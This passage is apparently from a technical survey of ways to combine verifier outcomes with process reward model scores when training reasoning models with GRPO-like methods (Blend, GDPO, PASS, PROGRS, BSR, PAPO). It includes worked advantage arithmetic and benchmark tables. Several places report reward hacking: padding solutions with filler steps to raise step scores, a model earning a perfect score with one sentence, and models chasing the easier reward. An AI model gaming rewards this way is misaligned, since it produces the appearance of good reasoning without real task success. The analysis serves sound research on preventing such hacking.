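The favoured wrong response gets an advantage of +2.31. Under the verifier alone, a correct response in a group with 2 correct out of 8 gets only +1.73. If all 8 responses were correct instead, every reward would rise by 1 − b and the advantages would not change, so training would make two of the correct responses less likely.

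In mixed groups, the weight works as intended. With 2 correct responses out of 8, the same spread of process scores and b = 0.05, a difference of 0.3 in process score changes the advantage by about 0.04. In the all-wrong group, the same difference changes it by 3.46, nearly a hundred times as much. Since about two-thirds of the groups in Xin's experiment were uniform, a small b would have limited the process score's effect in only about a third of the groups.

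Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is not quite exact. At b = 0.05, the standard deviation in the example is 0.0043, so adding a constant of 0.0001 would shrink the advantages by about 2%.

*SCOPE-RL* (2026) presents it as a benefit that a mixed reward produces nonzero advantages in groups where all the outcomes agree. But in those groups b no longer controls how strongly the process score affects training, even on the hard problems where PRMs are least reliable.

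### Experiments with blended rewards

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, compared a blended reward (Blend) with outcome rewards alone. Blend was a baseline for their method, PROF, which uses process scores only to choose which responses to train on. They trained on problems from NuminaMath, a collection of about 860,000, sampled 4 responses per prompt, and used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B as the process scorer. The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

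| Starting model | Outcome reward only | Blend |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% |

Almost all of the 7-billion-parameter model's loss in accuracy came from two competition sets. It fell from 20.6% to 15.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 64.4% to 58.0% on the 2023 AMC, while its accuracy on the other three benchmarks changed by half a point or less. The LLaMA model did worse on all five. Its average accuracy still rose from 11.6% before training to 15.7%, but this was only about a third of the gain it made with outcome rewards, probably because the PRM had learned from solutions by Qwen models, which look different from LLaMA's. Replacing the PRM with a smaller one from Skywork made little difference to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which averaged 47.5%.

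During training with Blend, the model's entropy quickly fell towards zero. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so a model with almost none writes nearly the same response every time. Responses also kept growing longer. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the model padding its solutions with repetitive steps to raise the average step score. For example, a solution with four steps that score 0.9 and one incorrect step that scores 0.1 has an average of 0.74. If the model adds five steps that restate known facts, each scoring 0.95, the average rises to about 0.85, although the error is still there.

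The two trends may reinforce each other. As responses become more alike, more groups should have uniform outcomes, and in those groups even a tiny difference in process score produces a full-size advantage.

Blend's stated weight for the process score is 0.8, but the effective weight is less clear. Ye and colleagues took the method and the weight from *ReasonFlux-PRM*, whose formula multiplies the outcome by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. However, they describe weighting the mean step score and adding it to the outcome reward, which could mean that the outcome kept its full weight. They also used outcomes of −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1, which doubles the gap between wrong and right. Group standardization removes the effect of the rewards' overall scale and of any constant added to them, so each possible formula is equivalent to the simple weighted average with some value of b.

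| Formula | Outcomes | Equivalent b | Lead an incorrect response needs to overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 × outcome + 0.8 × score | 0 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 × outcome + 0.8 × score | −1 and +1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| outcome + 0.8 × score | −1 and +1 | 0.29 | 2.50 (impossible) |

The choice of formula affects what the experiment shows. Under the second formula, Blend fails the order test, so its poor results are unsurprising. Under the third, Blend passes the order test in every mixed group and narrowly misses the sign test's limit of 0.25 for groups of 4. Uniform groups would then be the most likely source of the damage. Small groups are also more often uniform. For a problem that the model solves a quarter of the time, 32% of groups of 4 are uniform, compared with 10% of groups of 8.

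Blending also worked well in *ReasonFlux-PRM*. Its process score is the mean step score plus a multiple of a score for the whole response, so the range can exceed 1, which can make the order condition stricter than b < 1/2. Even so, blending raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 73.6% to 77.2% on MATH-500 and from 32.7% to 34.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. A second model, trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, rose from 89.6% to 94.8% on MATH-500.

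A better scorer explains only part of the disagreement. *ReasonFlux-PRM* also tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the scorer that Ye and colleagues used, and blending its scores with the outcome reward still raised MATH-500 accuracy to 74.8% for the first model and 92.8% for the second. The two papers also used different starting models and training problems, and either difference could matter.

The weight of 0.8 itself rests on a small test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

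| b | 2024 AIME | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0% | 73.6% |
| 0.3 | 13.3% | 74.4% |
| 0.5 | 13.3% | 75.2% |
| 0.8 | 20.0% | 76.8% |

The AIME has 30 problems, so the rise from 10% to 20% amounts to three more solved problems. The results show that a weight well above 0.5 can improve accuracy when the process score is informative enough, but they are weak evidence for using 0.8 with a different scorer or training set.

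VeriGate uses the PRM only in all-incorrect groups, but Agrawal and colleagues used it in every group. They added λ times the outcome reward to each step's process score, with λ set to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Raising λ did not consistently improve results, and it sometimes lowered accuracy on GSM8K and AMC problems.

A possible reason is that VeriGate adds up the rewards of all remaining steps, so the number of steps matters as well as their quality. Suppose λ = 1 and every step scores 0.9. A correct solution with 5 steps starts with a total of 5 × 1.9 = 9.5, while an incorrect one with 12 steps starts with 12 × 0.9 = 10.8. The incorrect solution has the higher total at the first step even though the outcome has its largest weight. When every response is wrong, the added term is zero for all, so λ has no effect.

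### Overwriting the last step's score

The process score can also contradict the verifier by being high for the step that states a wrong answer. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, where they trained an agent to analyse data by writing and running code. They used the weighted average with b = 0.5 and groups of 4, but replaced the last step's score with the outcome reward whenever the two differed.

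In effect, the last score always equals the outcome. For a response with T steps, the reward becomes

R = (1 − b + b/T) × outcome + (b/T) × sum of the other step scores

With 5 steps and b = 0.5, the outcome has a weight of 0.6 and the other steps share 0.4. With 20 steps the outcome's weight is only 0.525, so overwriting matters less as responses get longer. Overwriting does remove the possible tie at b = 0.5 between an incorrect response with a perfect process score and a correct one with a process score of zero, because neither case can occur any more.

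Overwriting the last score doesn't restore the weight in uniform groups. If all the responses are wrong, each has a last score of 0, so the earlier steps determine the advantages. This can even favour longer responses. An incorrect 5-step response whose first four steps score 1 has a mean of 0.8, while an incorrect 10-step response whose first nine steps score 1 has a mean of 0.9.

Starting from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, the agent still reached 78.73% on DABench and 64.84% on TableBench, two data analysis benchmarks, and beat the same model trained on outcome rewards alone. Entropy behaved quite differently from the Blend runs. With outcome rewards alone, it had fallen to about 0.12 after 200 steps and the reward had stopped rising, whereas with the blended reward it stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising. Because the blended reward includes the process score, its continued rise is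 weak evidence that the answers improved, but the benchmark results support that conclusion.

The scorer probably accounts for much of the success. Qiu and colleagues built a PRM, DataPRM, that can run code and inspect the data before it judges a step. It gives 1 for a sound step, 0.5 for a mistake that the agent can correct, such as a wrong file path, and 0 for an error that ruins the analysis. They tested it by having it choose among 16 solutions to each task in DABStep, another data analysis benchmark. Its choices were correct 40.9% of the time, compared with 38.0% for majority voting and 29.1% for a general mathematics PRM with 72 billion parameters. A scorer that did worse than majority voting, like the mathematics PRM, would have been a much harder test of the blending formula.

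### Standardizing each reward separately

The weight cancels because GRPO standardizes the sum of the rewards. A variant called Dr. GRPO prevents this by not dividing by the standard deviation. In the all-wrong group above, the favoured response would then get an advantage of 0.05 × 0.2 = +0.01 at b = 0.05 and +0.10 at b = 0.5. A correct response in a group with 2 correct out of 8 would get about +0.71 at b = 0.05.

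The alternative is to standardize each reward before adding them. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from the chip company Nvidia, propose this for any combination of rewards:

A = w₁ × standardized reward 1 + w₂ × standardized reward 2

GDPO then standardizes these sums again, over the whole batch of prompts instead of within each group. This keeps the size of the updates stable as the number of rewards grows.

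The motivating example for GDPO uses groups of two responses, with each response scored on two rewards of 0 or 1. The total rewards are 0 and 1 in the first group and 0 and 2 in the second, so the better response satisfies one criterion in the first group and both in the second. GRPO, using the sample standard deviation, gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both groups. With equal weights, GDPO gives −0.71 and +0.71 in the first group and −1.41 and +1.41 in the second, before normalizing across the batch.

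For outcomes and process scores, the important change is in uniform groups, where the standardized outcome is zero. The advantage there is b times the standardized process score, and b no longer cancels. With b = 0.05, the favoured wrong response in the example gets an advantage of 0.05 × 2.31 = +0.12 instead of +2.31. The batch step preserves these proportions between groups because it divides every advantage in the batch by the same number.

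Separate standardization also amplifies small differences in process score in mixed groups, which can put an incorrect response ahead of a correct one. Suppose 4 of 8 responses are correct. One correct response has a process score of 0.4, one incorrect response has 0.6, and the other six have 0.5. The standard deviation of the scores is 0.05, so the standardized scores of the first two are −2 and +2. With equal weights of 1, the correct response gets 1 − 2 = −1 and the incorrect one gets −1 + 2 = +1, which fails both the order test and the sign test. Standardizing the sum with b = 0.5 would keep the correct response ahead, since the sums before standardization are 0.7 for the correct response and 0.3 for the incorrect one.

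The condition for the order test therefore changes. In a group of G responses, two standardized process scores can differ by as much as √(2G), while the standardized outcomes of a correct and an incorrect response differ by at least 2. With weights of 1 − b on the outcome and b on the process score, correct responses always rank first if b/(1 − b) is below √(2/G). The limit on b is 1/3 for groups of 8 and about 0.26 for groups of 16. Tan and colleagues also standardize the two rewards separately in PAPO, but they compute the process term only among correct responses, which avoids this conflict.

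Liu and colleagues tested GDPO on rewards for correctness, format, length and working code, not on learned process scores. In mathematics, with rewards for accuracy and staying within a length limit, GDPO raised AIME accuracy by up to 6.3% over GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and up to 2.3% for a 4-billion-parameter one. Accuracy under GRPO began to fall after about 400 training steps, while under GDPO it kept improving. On a task that required calls to software tools, GRPO without standard-deviation normalization matched GDPO's gains in correctness, but the model did not learn the required format. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used GDPO to train a model that searches for information.

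In *Process Advantage Signal Shaping* (PASS), Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) address three problems with adding step scores to GRPO. They call the first "channel contamination": when GRPO standardizes process, outcome and format rewards together, the spread of one affects the size of the others. The cancellation of b is an extreme case, in which the outcome has no spread and the process score determines the advantage. PASS instead standardizes each reward separately within each group before combining them.

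The second problem, "resolution mismatch", arises when the units that receive scores don't match the decisions that should receive credit. A scorer may rate every token or line separately, even though a single decision, such as a substitution, takes several lines. PASS groups neighbouring parts of a response that have similar scores and gives every part in a group the same credit. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.79, 0.80, 0.35 and 0.33 might form one group of three and another of two.

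The third problem comes from adding up all future step scores. Each extra step raises the total if scores are positive, so responses grow longer, and lowers it if they are negative, so the model learns to stop too soon. PASS divides by length, so 10 steps and 20 steps of the same quality receive the same score.

PASS raised accuracy over the corresponding GRPO baseline in every setting Wang and colleagues tested. The settings covered mathematics, where a PRM supplied the step signal, and questions that require combining several facts, where the signal came from comparing the model's token probabilities with another model's. These gains come from all three changes together, so they are only indirect evidence for separate standardization.

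Even when the weight works as intended, a model may not prioritize correctness. Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to raise than another, models often concentrate on the easier one almost regardless of the weights. The process score can be the easier one, as it was for the model that earned a perfect score with a single sentence. Liu and colleagues address this by giving the easier reward only when the harder one has reached a threshold, which makes the process score depend on correctness instead of competing with it.

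## Centering process scores among incorrect responses

A process score can depend on correctness without a threshold that switches it off. PROGRS, the training method behind the four-number example, gives every response a process score but compares each incorrect response with the other incorrect responses in its group. Rezaei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) call this outcome-conditioned centering in *LLM Reasoning with Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Steps*, another version of the paper that reported the example. Wrong solutions usually have process scores well above zero, so adding the raw scores to the advantages would usually give them a bonus. After centering, a wrong solution gets a bonus only if its reasoning scores higher than the average wrong solution's to the same problem.

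### How PROGRS builds the advantage

For each group, PROGRS does the following:

1. It standardizes the verifier's results within the group, as GRPO does. This gives each response an outcome advantage, which is zero if the group is uniform.
2. A frozen PRM scores every step, and a formula turns the step scores into one process score S between 0 and 1, with a penalty for sharp swings between neighbouring steps.
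3. It computes m, the mean process score of the group's incorrect responses, and subtracts m from the score of each of them. Correct responses keep their raw scores.
4. It multiplies the resulting scores by a weight λ and adds them to the outcome advantages.

The advantage of response i is therefore

incorrect responses: Aᵢ = outcome advantage + λ(Sᵢ − m)

correct responses: Aᵢ = outcome advantage + λSᵢ

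PROGRS does not standardize this sum again, so λ keeps its effect in uniform groups, unlike the weight b in a blended reward.

The wrong solution to the four-number problem had a process score of 0.736, and the incorrect responses in its group averaged 0.643, so its centered score was 0.093. Suppose λ = 1 and this response belonged to a group of 8 with 2 correct responses, which would give it an outcome advantage of −0.577. Without centering, its total advantage would be −0.577 + 0.736 = 0.159, and training would make a wrong solution more likely. With centering, it would be −0.577 + 0.093 = −0.484.

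In the actual case, all the sampled responses were incorrect and the bonus was 0.046, which implies that λ was about 0.5. The table shows the advantage of the same response at both weights and in three kinds of group, with m fixed at 0.643.

| Correct responses out of 8 | λ | Without centering | With centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | +0.16 | −0.48 |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.21 | −0.53 |
| 1 | 1 | +0.36 | −0.28 |
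| 1 | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | +0.74 | +0.09 |
| 0 | 0.5 | +0.37 | +0.05 |

At λ = 0.5, the raw score is too small to make this response's advantage positive in either mixed group. Raw scores cause a more serious problem in the all-incorrect group, where they would give all 8 responses positive advantages, averaging +0.32. Because probabilities sum to one, making these wrong answers more likely takes probability away from responses that the model did not sample, including any correct ones. With centering, the advantages in an all-incorrect group sum to zero.

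### What centering does to the average update

Rezaei and colleagues argue that centering leaves the expected gradient unchanged, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual proof for baselines. Since π × ∇ log π equals ∇π, a constant b subtracted from the reward of every response changes the average update by

−b × sum over all responses of ∇π(response) = −b × ∇(1) = 0

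The proof requires the same b for every response, but PROGRS subtracts m for an incorrect response and zero for a correct one. Thomas and Brunskill (2017) point out in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* that a baseline that depends on the action can introduce bias, because it no longer factors out of the sum. *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes estimators that add a second term to correct for this, but the PROGRS advantage has no such term.

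The size of the change follows from a short calculation, which is original and does not come from the PROGRS paper. It assumes that the PRM is frozen and that the responses come from the current policy, and it ignores clipping. Let P be the probability that the model answers a given problem correctly. As *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, P is the sum of the probabilities of all correct responses, and it is the quantity that outcome rewards maximize. The probabilities of the incorrect responses add up to 1 − P. Summing over these responses alone gives

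sum over incorrect responses of π × ∇ log π = ∇(1 − P) = −∇P

This is zero only if P does not change with the parameters. Subtracting a fixed m from the process score of every incorrect response, where the score has weight λ, therefore changes the average update by −λm × (−∇P) = λm∇P. Adding λm to the reward for each correct answer would have exactly the same effect on the average update.

For example, suppose a model has only two possible responses, a correct one with probability 0.25 and an incorrect one with probability 0.75. A single parameter z, the log-odds of the correct response, controls the choice. Then ∇ log π is 0.75 for the correct response and −0.25 for the incorrect one. The average over both is 0.25 × 0.75 − 0.75 × 0.25 = 0, as the identity requires, but the incorrect response alone contributes −0.1875. If its process score is 0.643 and λ = 1, removing that score changes the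 average update of z by 0.643 × 0.1875 = +0.12, which makes the correct response more likely.

PROGRS subtracts the group's mean instead of a fixed number, so each incorrect response's score affects the amount subtracted from it. A similar dependence is harmless in ordinary group baselines. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that subtracting the mean reward of the whole group, without dividing by the standard deviation, only multiplies the average update by (G − 1)/G.

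The calculation for incorrect responses is similar. Let μ be the average process score of the model's incorrect responses to the problem, g be ∇ log π, and E denote an average over incorrect responses. Suppose a group contains n incorrect responses.

- Before centering, the terms Sᵢgᵢ add up to n × E[Sg] on average.
- The amount subtracted is m times the sum of the gᵢ, which is 1/n times the sum of Sⱼgᵢ over all pairs. The n pairs with i = j contribute E[Sg] each. The other n(n − 1) pairs involve two independent responses and contribute μ × E[g] each. The total is E[Sg] + (n − 1)μE[g].
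- The difference is (n − 1)(E[Sg] − μE[g]), which equals (n − 1)∇μ.

The last step holds because an incorrect response has probability π/(1 − P) among incorrect responses, and the gradient of the logarithm of that probability is g − E[g].

The remaining steps are to average over n and include the correct responses, whose average process score is ν. The process scores then contribute the following to the average update:

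without centering: λ[(ν − μ)∇P + P∇ν + (1 − P)∇μ]

with centering: λ[ν∇P + P∇ν + (1 − P − (1 − Pᴳ)/G)∇μ]

The ∇P term makes the model more accurate, while the ∇ν and ∇μ terms raise the scores of its correct and incorrect responses. Centering increases the multiplier of ∇P from ν − μ to ν and slightly reduces the incentive to write higher-scoring incorrect responses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes baselines, which change only the noise in the updates, from reward shaping, which changes what the model learns to maximize. By that distinction, centering in PROGRS is partly reward shaping.

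Related theory supports this result. *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2025) averages ∇ log π separately over correct and incorrect responses and shows that the difference between the two averages is ∇P divided by P(1 − P). So as long as training can still improve accuracy, the two averages cannot both be zero.

*Stratified GRPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of the same form for agents that answer questions using a search engine. It divides responses by features such as the number of searches and standardizes rewards within each division. The average update then contains only the gradients of the average reward within each division, with no term for how often the model's responses fall into each one. For a search agent, the missing term can matter because it would teach the agent how many searches to make. In PROGRS, the missing term rewarded the model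 for incorrect responses, and the outcome advantage already trains it to answer correctly.

The extra reward for correctness is fairly small. With λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.643, centering adds 0.32 to the multiplier of ∇P. The outcome advantages contribute about 2.0 when P = 0.25 and G = 8, so centering strengthens the gradient towards correct answers by about a sixth. Centering probably also helps by reducing noise, since it stops the updates from raising the probability of every wrong answer in an all-incorrect group. A training run that subtracts the whole group's mean process score from every response could separate the two effects, because it would reduce noise without adding the extra reward.

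### Results on the three tests

PROGRS passes the order test with its usual weight. In a mixed group, a correct response's outcome advantage is at least 2 higher than an incorrect one's, while an incorrect response's process bonus is always less than λ above a correct one's. Any weight λ up to 2 keeps every correct response ahead. The same limit holds without centering, so the order test does not show what centering adds.

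The sign test is harder to pass when few responses are correct. An incorrect response gets a positive advantage if λ(S − m) exceeds √(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of the group that is correct. With 1 correct response out of 8, this threshold is 0.38. If one incorrect response scores 0.9 and the other six score 0.4, their mean m is 0.47. At λ = 1, the high-scoring response gets a bonus of 0.43 and an advantage of +0.05.

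A weight of at most √(G − 1)/(G − 2) prevents this in every mixed group with at least 3 responses. The limit is about 0.87 for groups of 4 and 0.44 for groups of 8. At λ = 0.5, groups of 8 can still fail, but only in extreme cases, such as when one incorrect response scores 1 and the six others average below 0.12. Without centering, the limit for groups of 8 is only slightly lower, at 0.38. But at λ = 0.5, if only one response is correct, an incorrect response with an uncentered score above 0.76 causes a failure, and fluent wrong solutions can easily score that high.

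In an all-incorrect group, the PRM alone determines the advantages. The four-number solution scored above the other wrong solutions in its group, so training made it slightly more likely. Centering corrects for a PRM that generally scores wrong solutions too high, but it preserves their ranking, including any mistakes in it.

Because PROGRS does not standardize the sum, these mistakes have less influence than with a blended reward. In the earlier all-wrong group, the response with the highest process score was 0.2 above the mean, so at λ = 0.5 its advantage is +0.10, compared with +2.31 under a blended reward.

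PROGRS fails the optimum test because correct responses keep their raw scores. In the earlier example, the terse style is correct 60% of the time with an average process score of 0.2, and the elaborate style is correct 50% of the time with an average of 0.9. For simplicity, assume that these averages also hold among the correct responses alone and that each correct answer earns a reward of 1 plus 0.5 times its process score. Incorrect responses add nothing on average, because their centered scores average zero. The terse style therefore earns 0.6 × 1.1 = 0.66 on average, while the less accurate elaborate style earns 0.5 × 1.45 = 0.73.

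Centering the bonus among correct responses as well would remove this advantage in average reward. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) centers a different kind of score this way.

### Experiments with PROGRS

Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The process scores came from a frozen Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with the calibrated output layers from *Know What You Don't Know*. They trained the smaller model on problems from Level 5 of MATH, the hardest level. The baseline was DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with only outcome rewards.

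The table gives the smaller model's accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs. The number after each method's name is the group size.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 | MinervaMath | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-8 | 8.7 | 12.3 | 48.8 | 68.4 | 14.6 | 31.3 |
| DAPO-16 | 8.7 | 8.0 | 52.0 | 69.7 | 18.8 | 32.0 |
| PROGRS-4 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 50.3 | 74.1 | 23.6 | 35.7 |
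| PROGRS-8 | 12.0 | 10.7 | 59.0 | 74.9 | 22.1 | 35.1 |
| PROGRS-8 without centering | 12.0 | 8.3 | 54.0 | 67.8 | 20.2 | 30.8 |

PROGRS with groups of 8 beat DAPO with groups of 16 on all six benchmarks. With groups of 4, it still beat DAPO-16 on every benchmark except AMC 2023, where it scored 50.3% and DAPO-16 scored 52.0%. These results suggest that using process scores extracts more information from each response. However, the comparison counts only sampled responses and leaves out the compute PROGRS uses to run a 7-billion-parameter PRM on each one.

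Removing centering lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 67.8% on MATH-500 and from 35.1% to 30.8% on OlympiadBench, slightly below DAPO-8, which uses no process score. On AMC 2023 and MinervaMath, however, the uncentered version still beat DAPO-8 by more than 5 points. The simple average over the six benchmarks is 30.7% for DAPO-8, 32.2% for PROGRS without centering and 35.6% for full PROGRS. On average, then, the uncentered process score added 1.5 points, and centering added another 3.4.

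The AIME results do not show a clear benefit. On AIME 2024, PROGRS-8 scored 12.0% with or without centering. On AIME 2025, it scored 10.7%, below DAPO-8's 12.3%. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) notes that a single problem changes the score on either test by 3.33 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) evaluated nine models with 20 random seeds each and found that accuracy varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and up to 13 points on AMC 2023. PROGRS-8's lead over DAPO-16 on AMC 2023 is about three of the test's 40 problems.

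The MATH-500 result is more reliable. PROGRS-8 and the version without centering differed by 7.1 points, with standard deviations over the ten runs of 0.8 points and about 1 point. If the ten runs repeated only the evaluation, these figures leave out the variation between training runs, but that variation may also be small on this benchmark. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, MATH-500 accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.8 points across three training runs, although with different models.

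Rezaei and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy without centering to reward hacking, citing longer responses as evidence. Average length rose from 1,157 to 1,274 tokens on AIME 2025 and from 958 to 976 on OlympiadBench. But it fell slightly on MinervaMath and AMC 2023, and the largest increase was only about 10%. When Tan and colleagues trained on rubric scores alone, responses became far longer and accuracy collapsed. The verifier's contribution to the advantage may have prevented a similar collapse when Rezaei and colleagues trained without centering.

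### Centering with a bounded bonus

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) applies the same idea to agents that fix bugs in real software, where the verifier runs the project's tests. In its method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding (BSR), the model being trained takes the place of a separate PRM. It compares pairs of its own failed attempts at the same task and judges which one made more progress. The model is given the correct fix when judging, but not when attempting the task.

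BSR turns these comparisons into a score for each attempt, sets scores close to the average to zero, and centers the rest. It then rescales them so that the largest absolute value is 1 and multiplies them by a limit, which is 0.15 in the main experiments. A failed attempt therefore gets a reward between −0.15 and +0.15, while a successful one gets 1. BSR can also add a centered bonus, with its own limit, to successful attempts. Every success gets a higher reward than every failure as long as the two limits add up to less than 1.

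This guarantees the right order, but an incorrect response can still get a positive advantage. In a group of 8 with one success, the bonuses of the failures add up to zero, so the mean reward is 1/8 = 0.125. A failure that earns 0.15 is above the mean, so its advantage is positive. Limiting the bonus to at most 1/G would prevent this. The weight in a blended reward has to meet the same condition.

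When every attempt in a group fails, GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel the limit, just as it cancels the weight in a blended reward. BSR can also work with an algorithm that subtracts the mean reward of the other attempts but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which preserves the limit's effect.

Wu and colleagues tested BSR on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. BSR raised the accuracy of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 31.0% to 33.2% after 270 training steps and from 32.1% to 34.7% after 400. The gain for the 32-billion-parameter model, from 34.4% to 35.5%, is smaller than the baseline's standard deviation of 1.7 points over three evaluations. Random bonuses of the same size gave the smaller model 30.9%, so the gain came from the information in the comparisons and not just from nonzero advantages in groups where every response failed.

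For the same model after 270 steps, Wu and colleagues also varied which attempts received a bonus. The table includes the share of tasks the model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Attempts that receive a bonus | Average accuracy | Solved in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Successes only | 32.0% | 44.0% |
| Successes and failures | 33.1% | 44.6% |
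| Failures only | 33.2% | 46.6% |

Ranking the failures accounts for nearly all of the gain in average accuracy. Ranking the successes as well did not raise average accuracy further, and the model solved fewer tasks at least once in three attempts. The differences are small, but one possible reason for the drop is that rewarding the highest-scoring successes makes the model's solutions more alike, so repeated attempts solve fewer distinct tasks.

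## Scoring correct and incorrect responses on separate scales

PROGRS compares incorrect responses only with each other, while correct ones keep their raw process scores. PAPO, which Tan and colleagues built after their run on rubric scores collapsed, compares correct responses with each other and gives incorrect ones no process score. HERO, from Meta, ranks both kinds but gives each its own range of rewards. These methods try to stop the process score from moving a response across the line between correct and incorrect.

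### Standardizing process scores among correct responses

PAPO adds two advantages that it computes separately:

A = outcome advantage + process advantage

The outcome advantage is the ordinary GRPO advantage, computed over the whole group. For the process advantage, a judge scores only the correct responses, and PAPO subtracts the mean of these scores from each one and divides by their standard deviation. Incorrect responses get a process advantage of zero. If a group has only one correct response, that response also gets zero because there are no other correct responses to compare it with.

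Suppose that 4 of 8 responses are correct and that the judge gives them rubric scores of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0. The scores have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.415.

| Response | Outcome advantage | Process advantage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, score 1 (two responses) | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.90 |
| Correct, score 0.5 | +1.00 | −0.30 | +0.70 |
| Correct, score 0 | +1.00 | −1.51 | −0.51 |
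| Incorrect (four responses) | −1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

The third row is a flawed correct response. Outcome rewards alone would make it more likely, and PAPO makes it less likely.

When all responses are correct, the outcome advantage is zero but the process advantage remains, so the group still provides a training signal. But standardization magnifies small differences. If seven correct responses score 1 and the eighth scores 0.5, the eighth gets a process advantage of −2.65, although the rubric uses 0.5 for minor errors and omissions.

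### PAPO on the three tests

By design, PAPO passes only half of the sign test. An incorrect response can never get a positive advantage, because its outcome advantage is at most zero and its process advantage is zero. But a correct response can get a negative advantage, which Tan and colleagues intend as a penalty for poor reasoning. In their training run, the lowest advantage among correct responses was about −1.49.

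The order test depends on the group size. The following arithmetic is original and does not come from the PAPO paper. In a group of G responses with k correct, the lowest possible process advantage is −√(k − 1), which occurs when one correct response scores below the rest and the rest all tie. The outcome advantages of a correct and an incorrect response differ by G/√(k(G − k)). The correct response therefore always stays ahead if

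k(k − 1)(G − k) < G²

For groups of 8, the left side is largest when 5 or 6 responses are correct, but even then it is 60 and the right side is 64. For groups of 9, the left side can reach 90, which exceeds the right side's 81. So 8, the group size Tan and colleagues used, is the largest at which PAPO is certain to pass.

In a group of 16 responses with 12 correct, the outcome advantage is +0.58 for each correct response and −1.73 for each incorrect one. If one correct response has a process score of 0 and the other eleven have a score of 1, the low-scoring response has a process advantage of −3.32. Its total advantage is −2.74, so training penalizes it more than the four incorrect responses. A process score of 0.5 instead of 0 would give the same result.

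Multiplying the process advantage by a weight of at most 0.68 would guarantee the right order in groups of 16, and a weight of 0.5 would do so in groups of up to 28. However, the smaller weight may reduce accuracy. With groups of 8, where the order was already safe, halving the weight lowered accuracy on OlympiadBench by about 3 points.

PAPO also fails the optimum test. In the earlier example, the terse style is correct 60% of the time and the elaborate style 50%. If the model uses both equally and the groups are large, the outcome advantage averages +0.10 for terse responses and −0.10 for elaborate ones. If the elaborate style always gets the higher process score, the process advantage among correct responses is −0.91 for terse ones and +1.10 for elaborate ones. Averaged over all responses in each style, the process advantage is −0.55 for terse and +0.55 for elaborate, so training moves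 the model towards the less accurate style. This would happen even if the two process scores were 0.20 and 0.21.

### Limiting the process score when it conflicts with the outcome

A different way of adding the two advantages keeps the order right at any group size. Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, use the name "advantage priority inversion" for cases where a secondary signal reverses the sign of the primary one. Their method, Primary Advantage Policy Optimization, has the same abbreviation as that of Tan and colleagues but is a separate invention. With correctness as the primary signal and the process score as the secondary one, its rule is

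same sign: A = outcome advantage + α × process advantage

opposite signs: A = outcome advantage × [1 − tanh(α × |process advantage| / |outcome advantage|)]

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows, so the factor in brackets is always positive. A conflicting process score can therefore shrink the outcome advantage almost to zero but cannot change its sign.

In the group of 16 above, with α = 1, this rule would give the low-scoring correct response an advantage just above zero instead of −2.74. The method then standardizes all the advantages in the group again, which lowers this response to about −0.15 and leaves the incorrect ones at about −1.70. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this second standardization can change the sign of an advantage, and they prove only that it preserves the order of the advantages.

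Their proof covers only responses whose outcome advantage is not zero, so it excludes groups whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. In those groups, the rule returns α times the process advantage, and the final standardization cancels α. If every response is incorrect, the process score alone sets the advantages at full size, as in a blended reward. PAPO, as Tan and colleagues define it, avoids this by never giving process scores to incorrect responses.

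### Experiments with PAPO

Tan and colleagues compared PAPO with a version that standardizes the process score over the whole group, counting incorrect responses as 0. The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training signal | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 46.3% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 80.2% |
| Process score standardized over the whole group | 49.6% | 12.5% | 10.4% | 81.2% |
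| PAPO | 51.3% | 15.8% | 13.1% | 82.3% |

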